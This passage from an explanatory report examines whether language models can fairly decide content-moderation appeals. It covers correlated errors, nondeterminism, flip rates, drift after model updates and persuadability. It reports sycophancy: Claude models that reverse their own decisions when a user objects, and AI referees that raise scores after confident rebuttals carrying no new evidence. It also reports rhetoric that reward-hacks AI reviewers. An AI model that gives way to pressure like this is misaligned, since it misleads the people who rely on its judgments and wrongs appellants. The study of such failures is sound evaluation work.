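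Most of these models ignored sympathy, which suits appeals that claim an automated decision was wrong but could be a problem for appeals that ask for clemency. In one variation, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The model mentioned the defendant's good deeds and then dismissed them. An operator that wants leniency would have to check that the model follows an instruction to show it.

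### Moderation benchmarks from 2026

Models may be worse at applying permissions, including exemptions, than bans. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) wrote four sets of rules for settings such as esports chat and shopping reviews, and asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to apply them to 2,000 texts. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed, so the same insult could be acceptable in one setting and a violation in another. The models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules permitted something they were trained to treat as harmful. The football supporter's appeal depends on a permission of this kind.

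In a second task, models had to identify every violation in a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when Dong and colleagues pooled all the violations, but 0.54 when they gave each type equal weight, because it missed rarer types such as drug abuse.

More recent models scored only slightly higher than Bluesky's own moderation system on flagged posts, which are the posts that appeals come from. The Bluesky study, from September 2026, gave Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and several open models the platform's full policy. On a sample of flagged posts, the models reached an F1 score of 0.92 and Bluesky's system 0.91. The gap was much larger on random posts, where Gemini 3.5 reached 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22, mostly because Bluesky's system missed so many violations.

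*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models of a newer type that reads ordinary language but returns a choice and a probability instead of text. One model, Jev, generally chose the right rule more often when it also saw similar past decisions. The other, Laya, mostly flagged more or fewer posts when it saw them, without getting better at telling which ones to flag. An operator could use the probabilities to send doubtful appeals to a person. Jev's confidence was useful for this in several tests, although it did not consistently match how often Jev was right.

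Benchmarks can also leave out awkward cases. Mazzoni and Failla dropped 175 sentences from one dataset because each broke more than one rule and their benchmark's format allowed only one answer. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but an appeals system has to decide such cases too.

### When the second model repeats the first one's mistake

An appeal is useful only if the adjudicator can catch the first system's mistakes. Suppose a second model misjudges 10% of all posts. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would also misjudge 10% of the posts that the first system got wrong, and would correct the other 90%. If the two systems tend to make the same errors, it would correct fewer.

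The Bluesky data give a rough estimate of how many deserving appeals a model would reject. Bluesky's system had flagged 1,000 of the posts in the study, and the annotators judged 163 of them harmless, so the people who wrote those 163 would deserve to win an appeal. The models' precision (0.87 to 0.88) and recall (0.96 to 0.98) on the 1,000 posts imply that they flagged between two thirds and three quarters of the 163 again. The same calculation for random posts implies that Gemini 3.5 flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless ones.

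When the researchers replaced the written policy with examples of Bluesky's past decisions, GPT-5.6 repeated more of the mistakes than before, nearly nine in ten, while Gemini 3.5 repeated slightly fewer, about six in ten. Some of the examples were presumably mistakes themselves, which may have misled GPT-5.6.

These figures probably overstate the problem for appeals. The models received no indication that anyone disputed the flag and no explanation from the author. Four of the nine categories concerned sexual content or nudity, where the boundary is particularly vague. The annotators were the researchers, not professional moderators. Still, the gap between 1.5% and two thirds is very large.

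Two models can share a mistake because they learned from similar data, or because the case would mislead almost anyone. Multiple-choice questions help separate these explanations because they offer several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

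Later work found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, so this doesn't prove that training is the cause. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, but a difference that large suggests that hard questions aren't the only reason the models' errors are correlated.

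An operator who takes a vote among several models could get less accurate decisions than by using the best model alone. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was often outvoted.

Different moderation systems may well make the same mistake about the supporter's post. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they tended to flag reclaimed terms and counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate. The services relied heavily on words that name a group. If her platform sent the appeal to a different company's system of that generation, she could easily lose again.

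Using the same company's model for both the first decision and the appeal is probably worse. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and compared the marks with the true answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, and often overrated models from its own company the most, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. A platform that uses one family of models for both steps should therefore expect to grant too few appeals, although the study used exam questions and the effect on appeals could be larger or smaller.

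GPT-4o's marks in the Polish examination look more like leniency towards fluent legal prose than favouritism. It gave all three judgments between 85 and 90 points and ranked Claude's above the one from its own company's model.

Correlated errors can also get into the answer key. Dong and colleagues labelled their texts with a committee of three models and asked human experts to label the texts on which all three disagreed. If all three models made the same mistake, the answer key recorded it as correct, and a tested model that also made it was marked correct.

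### An invented example with 10,000 appeals

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 appeals, of which 3,000 contest wrong first decisions and 7,000 contest correct ones. A model grants 85% of the 3,000 and 10% of the 7,000. It therefore grants 3,250 appeals, 2,550 correctly and 700 wrongly, and wrongly refuses 450.

The model decides 88.5% of the appeals correctly, but more than one in five of its grants is wrongful, and 450 people lose appeals they should have won. The overturn rate, which is the usual public statistic, would not reveal the model's 1,150 mistakes, because at 32.5% it is close to the true share of automated decisions that were wrong (30%).

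The 85% is an assumption, and the Bluesky results suggest it could be optimistic. The second row of the table uses rates close to those the study implies, with the model granting 30% of the deserving appeals and 3% of the others. The last row represents an adjudicator that refuses everyone.

| Adjudicator (invented) | Grants | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
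| Model in the example | 3,250 | 700 | 450 | 88.5% |
| Model with rates like those on Bluesky | 1,110 | 210 | 2,100 | 76.9% |
| Refuses every appeal | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare these adjudicators. The second one is right more than three quarters of the time but fails most of the people appeals exist to help. A single average, such as Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, doesn't show which of the two kinds of mistake became rarer.

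Wrongful refusals are also harder to notice, because the platform's records show them as ordinary refusals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an out-of-court body reveals one when it reverses a platform's decision, but very few users take their case that far.

The share of wrong first decisions matters as much as the model does. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 appeals contested wrong decisions, the same model from the first row would correctly grant 850 appeals and wrongly grant 900, so more than half of its grants would be mistakes.

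## Would the same appeal get the same answer twice?

A model may grant an appeal one day and refuse the identical appeal the next. At least one of those decisions is wrong, and nothing in the case file explains the difference. Courts treat deciding by chance as misconduct. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) cites the example of James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court permanently removed from the bench after he settled a hard child custody case with a coin toss.

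Deciding like cases alike also has practical benefits. People learn what a rule allows by seeing how others fare under it. When outcomes vary by chance, people can also gain by appealing repeatedly. An appellant with a 10% chance of an undeserved grant on each attempt has a 41% chance of getting at least one in five attempts.

The verdict on the football supporter's appeal could change, even with the same post and the same rule, if the platform ran the same prompt again, put the material in a different order, reworded its instructions or switched to a newer version of the model.

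### Why temperature zero isn't enough

An LLM writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At a temperature of 1, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same appeal can easily differ. At zero, it always picks the top-scoring token, which should produce the same text every time.

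In practice the text still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process several users' requests in one batch to save time, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many people are using the model at that moment, so the supporter's verdict can too.

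The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on each text alone and then in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions. The top token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of predictions where the two leading tokens were closest. But a verdict with reasons can run to hundreds of tokens, and each token influences the ones after it. At the same rate of change, about 43% of 300-token answers would diverge somewhere.

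When Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most differences like this are harmless, but in a close appeal, a different word early in the reasoning could lead to the opposite verdict.

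An operator that runs its own servers can make them add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines did this and got 1,000 identical answers, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator that rents a model usually can't make this change, and sometimes can't set the temperature either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the provider's service rejected the temperature setting for both rented models.

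A model that gives identical output for identical input can still treat similar cases differently. Two people who lose their accounts for quoting the same slur will write different appeals. With a fixed order of addition, each appeal would get the same verdict every time, but if the case is nearly tied, a trivial difference in phrasing could still mean that one person wins and the other loses.

### Flip rate and kappa

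The *flip rate* is the share of cases whose verdict changes when something irrelevant changes. When the only change is running the model again, researchers calculate it in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same model and appeal. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to an appeal in 90% of independent runs. Then 10% of runs depart from the usual answer. Two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), because either one can be the exception. A set of 20 runs will include both verdicts 88% of the time.

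Agreement between two adjudicators, such as a model and a person, needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa makes it:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them grants and refuses. Suppose a model and a person each refuse 90% of appeals. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The 90% sounds impressive, but the model grants only half of the appeals that the person grants.

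Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report both percentage agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 LLM judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. On one widely used test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute gaps like this to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if chance agreement were one in three, as they assume. The percentage also leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them, which could explain some of the gap. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, especially for appeals, where refusals often far outnumber grants.

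### Scores that contradict choices

A model can also contradict itself when asked for the same judgment in two formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also choose between them in pairs. The choice conflicted with the scores in 23.32% of pairs, for example when the lower-scored answer won or when the model preferred one of two answers with equal scores. The choices conflicted with each other in 15.22% of the small groups tested, where either A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, or ties produced a similar contradiction.

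Wang and colleagues argue that the conflicts between scores and choices come mainly from rounding to whole numbers. An answer with a 60% chance of a 4 gets a 4 whether the other 40% is on a 5 or a 3. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Their method takes such averages on a finer scale and, for pairs, combines the model's probabilities from both orders. This reduced the two kinds of contradiction to 14.89% and 4.40%. Accuracy also improved, so the method did more than make the errors consistent.

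A platform might well use scores to decide appeals and comparisons to order them in a queue. It could then refuse one appeal and grant another that it had ranked lower in the queue.

### The same prompt, run again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put 500 legal questions to three leading models of 2024, with the facts and the best arguments for each side. They took the questions from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, so all of them were hard. They asked each question 20 times at temperature zero.

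Later studies mostly use easier material. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four newer judges compare chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) did the same with two small OpenAI models on 29 deliberately close comparisons. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times each. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev, the moderation-benchmark model that returns a probability instead of text, checked answers against marking criteria five times.

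| Judge | Runs | What counts as a change | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 20 | Question got both answers | 10.6% | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme |
| GPT-4o | 20 | Question got both answers | 43.0% | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme |
| Gemini 1.5 | 20 | Question got both answers | 50.4% | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | Verdict flipped | 0.13% | Ayyagari |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | Verdict flipped | 4.9% | Ayyagari |
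| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | Run departed from the majority | 2.8% | Yagubyan |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | Run departed from the majority | 7.9% | Yagubyan |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | Verdicts not all the same | 38.7% | *Rating Roulette* |
| Jev | 5 | At least one change | 2.9% | *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* |

The rates can't be compared directly because the tasks and definitions differ. The rates in the top three rows are high partly because one differing answer in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had only one such answer. But the differences between judges on the same task are real and large. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company as Haiku, flipped 5% to 10% of its verdicts in Ayyagari's test, so an operator can't infer one model's stability from another's.

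Models change their verdicts mostly in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. Every verdict that Jev changed had an average probability within ten points of 50%. At the default temperature, Yagubyan's judges departed from their majority verdict in 13.6% of runs on average, but about a third of the questions never flipped and one had a flip rate of 56%. The order of the answers also varied between those runs, so the average doesn't reflect chance alone. Appeals probably contain more close cases than ordinary moderation, so a flip rate measured on random posts would be too low for appeals.

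A reader might not notice the inconsistency from the model's reasons. A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite conclusions on one of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments.

A model's results can also be stable but inaccurate. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested how well small open models flag harmful content. Their error rates barely changed with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, but one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items.

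### Order and wording

The order of the material can change the verdict because a model can favour whatever comes first or last. When Norman and colleagues swapped the two chatbot answers in each comparison, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of items in an easier test and 17% in a harder one. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of items in the harder test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on the harder test than on the easier one, so the problem may be shrinking in stronger models. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts most consistently but also had the strongest preference for one position. Suttle and Lillis tested arguments instead of chatbot answers and found that reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

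A prompt for judging an appeal has to put either the platform's reason or the appellant's reply first, and the order could affect the verdict. An operator can run the prompt in both orders and treat the verdict as doubtful if it changes.

Wording is harder to control because the same instruction can be phrased in many ways. Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning, one describing the model as an impartial judge and the other asking it to act as a fair evaluator and giving step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

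In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how wording affects models' judgments in insurance disputes, which are close to real appeals. In one case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and it later injures their daughter. The model has to judge whether ordinary speakers of English would consider him covered. The researchers phrased 138 such questions in nine ways, for example by asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered him. Across 15 models, these small changes could produce very different conclusions. Some of the phrasings contain double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were open ones that are now dated. But the researchers also point out that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit the effect.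 An insurer that runs its own appeals system would be in a position to do so, because it writes the prompt.

A result from content moderation is more reassuring. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how detailed the instructions were. But many of the posts were probably easy, and changing the level of detail is a weaker test than rephrasing the question.

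### A new version of the model

The largest changes come from replacing the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked successive models to review the same machine learning conference submissions with the same prompt. The share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 submissions. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers.

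The two Opus versions ranked a further 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. But the standard for acceptance had risen, so 25 papers went from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Guo tried to keep the standard constant by stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but the two versions remained 79 points apart.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate the critiques alone. Critiques by the newer Opus lowered the acceptance share by 35 points, averaged over the two versions that rated them. Guo also had the critiques rewritten in neutral language. Those from the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in those from the older one, and the paper's text supported most of the weaknesses in both. So the newer model seems to have become stricter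 largely because it found more to criticise, which an instruction about the acceptance rate doesn't address.

Peer review differs from appeals, and a newer model might become more lenient about appeals instead. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of model versions marked school essays and found that severity changed in all five, but not in a consistent direction. Agreement with human markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A model update could therefore make an appeals system much stricter or much more lenient, even if the rules stay the same and users aren't told.

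When a new version of a judge model gives different results, some of the difference can be ordinary noise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, changing the version altered 27.3% of the items that a judge placed in its top 30%, but running the same version twice altered 18.2%. To interpret a difference between versions, an operator needs to know how much the results vary between runs of the same version.

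Keeping an old version of a model helps only until the provider withdraws it. Google withdrew an older Gemini model from its cloud platform during Ayyagari's study, which ended a planned comparison. Even a fixed version may behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model in June and again in August, under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One of the measured biases had halved, while a related one was unchanged. The paper suggests that changes in the software around the model may be the cause.

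### Are people more consistent?

People often disagree about the same case. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, himself included, and a news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, recounts that Meta's systems flagged the video 45 times. One human reviewer then found a violation and another found none. Meta's policy experts agreed with the second reviewer, as did the Oversight Board.

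Rates of human disagreement are harder to find than examples of it. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, disputes solely between human moderators make up about 7% of all moderation actions. This figure probably underestimates how often moderators would disagree, because a dispute can appear only when a second moderator looks at the same comment.

In peer review of 36,464 conference submissions, Guo found that one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Three recent models predicted the average of two reviewers' ratings better than a third reviewer did, by 0.17 to 0.21, but the samples were small enough that the true advantage could be about zero.

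These figures compare different people, while a repeated run compares a model with itself. A fairer test would give one reviewer the same appeal twice, some weeks apart. But the total amount of luck matters most to the appellant. Under human review, her result depends on which reviewer gets her case and on that reviewer's mood or attention. Using a single model removes the first kind of luck and leaves only variation between runs. One current model is therefore probably more consistent on a given day than a large team of reviewers. It may not be over a year, because a team changes gradually, while a model update can change verdicts across all appeals at once.

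Greater consistency can also mean that one reading of an unclear rule always prevails. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays from Thailand's bar exam. They all agreed where the marking rules were clear, but when the rules didn't cover a point, two examiners took one coherent reading and the third took another. Twenty-two of the models took a reading the same as or close to the majority's, and none consistently took the other. A candidate who needed the minority reading would have a chance with a human examiner but almost none with a model. This is an improvement if the majority reading is right, but the models' agreement doesn't settle whether it is.

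### Taking a vote

The obvious remedy for random variation is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. If the usual answer appears in 90% of independent runs, a majority of three gives it in

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or 97.2% of cases. The first term is the chance that all three runs agree on the usual answer, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Two separate votes of this kind would disagree about 5% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs.

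Voting helps least in the closest cases. If the usual answer appears in only 55% of runs, a majority vote of three runs gives that answer 57.5% of the time. Yagubyan found that a vote of 11 runs was enough on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability, but for the least stable questions even 50 were not enough. The 57.5% figure also assumes that the runs are independent. At temperature zero, several runs may round every number the same way and so repeat one result, so an operator that uses voting should probably set the temperature above zero.

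Taking a majority vote across several runs makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the model wrongly refuses the supporter's appeal in 90% of runs because it treats any slur as a violation. Her chance of winning is 10% on a single run, but falls to 2.8% if the majority of three runs decides. Voting reduces the variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake they tend to share. Running the model in both orders, or with several phrasings, can cancel biases that depend on order or phrasing, but not a misreading of the rule that persists through all of them.

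A split vote can still be a useful signal. Three runs split 27% of the time when the model gives its usual answer on 90% of runs, and 74% of the time when it does so on 55%. An operator could send appeals with split votes to a person, after checking before launch how many to expect. This would miss any appeal that the model wrongly refuses on every run.

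## Can a well-argued appeal win when it should lose?

An appeal is pointless if nothing in it could change the decision. If a platform's model would refuse the football supporter whatever she wrote, she has had no real hearing. But suppose the man who shouted the slur loses his account for posting it as an insult and sends a more eloquent appeal than hers. Restoring his account because his appeal is well written would also be unfair.

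*Persuadability* is how far an adjudicator's verdict depends on who argues and how well, when the case itself stays the same. Some persuadability is desirable, because a good argument can point out an exemption that the adjudicator missed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, don't think there is a correct amount. They treat the choice as partly a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue badly.

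### Four advocates and 20 judges

To measure persuadability, Suttle and Lillis took 15 court appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Competent experts can decide such cases either way, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win. The 20 judge models were paired so that one in each pair reasoned at length before answering and the other reasoned less or not at all.

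Chance determined which advocate argued for which side. If a judge cared only about the case, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. *Pairwise persuadability* measures the distance from half:

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that the two advocates won and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p*₂ is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. The value is 0 when both win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins. *Population persuadability* combines all six pairs of advocates:

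*P* = Σ |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*N*,

where the sum runs over the pairs and *N* is the total number of trials. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget, the winning margins over 600 trials added up to 124, so *P* is 124 / 1,200, or about 0.10.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. *P* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The range was 66% to 79% for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

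*P* slightly overstates persuadability because its formula doesn't account for which advocate each margin favours, so margins that arise by chance never cancel out. A judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04 over 600 trials.

A low *P* can also be a bad sign. A judge may score low because it sticks to its own assessment of the case, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest *P*, apparently because it was close to guessing. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

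Reversing the order of the arguments changed the fewest verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 11%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has a substantial effect on nearly all the judges, because the judges varied less when they decided the same cases repeatedly without any arguments. That conclusion seems too strong for the steadiest models. Gemini gave its usual verdict in about 92% of the runs without arguments, so two of those runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, and order may have had no effect on its verdicts. The evidence for an effect is better for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of its runs without arguments would disagree at most 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts.

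### When only the appellant argues

In a typical platform appeal, nobody argues for the first decision. The closest match is a set of one-sided trials that Suttle and Lillis ran on the same cases. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the opposite result from GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate.

Judges received the argument in one of two ways. In the first, the judge read it in a new prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision, as a fresh adjudicator would. In the second, the judge saw its own earlier answer, followed by the argument as a user's reply, as happens when a platform lets the same model hear an appeal against its own decision. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, for selected judges at their higher reasoning setting.

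| Judge | Argument only | Argument after its own earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 69% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

Suttle and Lillis expected the earlier decision to anchor the judge and make it harder to persuade. This happened with the GPT, DeepSeek and larger Qwen models. The Claude models were instead 31 to 59 percentage points more likely to change their verdict when they saw that they had already given one. The facts and the argument were the same in both versions, so the law can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give way without good reason to the person addressing it.

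A common suggestion is to have the adjudicator decide without seeing the earlier verdict. On these figures, that would help a lot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but do harm with DeepSeek, which changed its verdict in three quarters of cases after reading one side's argument. An operator would have to test the model it uses.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different problem. It changed its verdict about as rarely as two ordinary runs might differ, even though professional judges had disagreed on these cases and the argument came from the best advocate available. Perhaps its first decision had already taken the argument into account. But it might also keep its verdict when an appellant raises a good new point, which would make her appeal a formality.

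### The same argument as a reply and side by side

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, so they can show whether a change of mind is an improvement. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models from 2024 and 2025 answer such questions, then showed each model another model's reasoning for a different answer. The reasoning came either as a user's reply or in a new prompt that presented both answers side by side and asked the model to choose the more accurate one. The model's original answer was right in roughly half the cases.

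| How the other answer arrived | Switched, all cases | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31% | 56% |
| As a reply, with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45% | 66% |
| As a reply, formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16% | 32% |
| As a reply, "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the same reasoning more often when it came in a user's reply than when it was presented side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, accepting it 38% of the time in a reply and 46% side by side. The side-by-side format was also better at correcting mistakes. In that format, models gave up wrong answers 25 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 21 points for a reasoned reply and 17 for a bare assertion.

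The bare assertion succeeded even though it gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi take this as evidence that a casual, confident style can matter more than substance. The wording of the prompts probably exaggerates the effect, because a model could read "The answer should be C" as a correction from someone who has the answer key, while the formal version explicitly asked the model to consider its own earlier analysis. Still, an appellant could write "This decision should be reversed", and an adjudicator shouldn't treat that as a correction.

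Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison. This fits the results for the Claude models but seems to conflict with those for DeepSeek and Qwen. The likely reason is that the side-by-side prompt included reasoning for both answers, while removing the earlier decision from the one-sided trials also removed the only case for the other side. A model judging an appeal in a new session should therefore probably see the reasons for the first decision, but not presented as its own.

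Models that review scientific papers show the same weakness. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised papers and then received confident rebuttals with no new evidence. It raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttals and suggests sycophancy as a possible cause.

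People may err in the other direction and give arguments too little weight. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of a large machine learning conference, found that a reviewer's score before the rebuttal predicted a score change much better than whether the authors had supported their reply with evidence. Reviewers who gave low scores at first tended to raise them. This could mean people barely listen to rebuttals, or only that low scores have more room to rise.

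*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) has a set-up much closer to a platform appeal. A model approves or denies customers' requests using numbered criteria and a sheet of verified facts. The customer also makes an unverified claim, either within the request or in a separate message. The models could give the same claim more weight when it came in a separate message. One version of the instructions warns the model that anything a customer adds after a decision is still unverified. An operator could also avoid follow-up messages by putting the appeal in the case file and having the model judge the whole file in one prompt.

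### A second model to argue for the first decision

If one-sided argument is the problem, the platform could supply the opposing argument. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which one model prosecutes, another defends and a third decides. They cite research in which this arrangement reduced invented facts and improved decisions on ambiguous content. Suttle and Lillis also think that sycophancy largely disappears when two parties argue, because the model no longer has a single user to agree with.

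But a second advocate brings back the problem of unequal skill. Even the strongest judges favoured the better advocate in 66% to 79% of trials in their most lopsided pairing. If the platform's advocate is a leading model and the supporter has typed 120 words on her phone, a persuadable judge tends to favour the platform. Adding the second advocate would probably reduce wrongful grants but could increase wrongful refusals.

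The platform could reduce the imbalance by limiting its advocate to naming the rule and the evidence, or by offering the appellant a model to help her state her case. Either change would need testing with appeals from ordinary people, since both sides in the court cases had advocates that write fluently.

### Better points or better prose?

Persuadability does less harm if strong advocates win because they notice relevant points that weaker ones miss. Suttle and Lillis tested whether content matters by having GPT-4o argue against itself before four judges, giving only one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. They then did the same with GPT-5.1. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, but eight out of eight would be very unlikely by chance. GPT-4o, the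 weaker advocate, gained more from the summary.

The differences between countries are weak evidence of a similar pattern. Models know more US law than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a sound legal argument in a US case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, judges were more persuadable in the US cases than in the Irish ones, but the variation between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of the 40.

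Some of what persuades models doesn't seem to persuade people. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and judged which argument in each pair was more likely to convince a court. Like the judge models, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The graduates' ratings are an unreliable standard, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (a kappa of 0.12).

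The Qwen judge models favoured the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A style of appeal that works on one platform could therefore fail on another, or stop working when a platform changes its model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested the effect of form more directly and on newer judges. They had two models rewrite 120 conference papers in 12 ways, telling them to keep the scientific content. For instance, one rewrite emphasized the reported results more, and another emphasized them less. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored every version.

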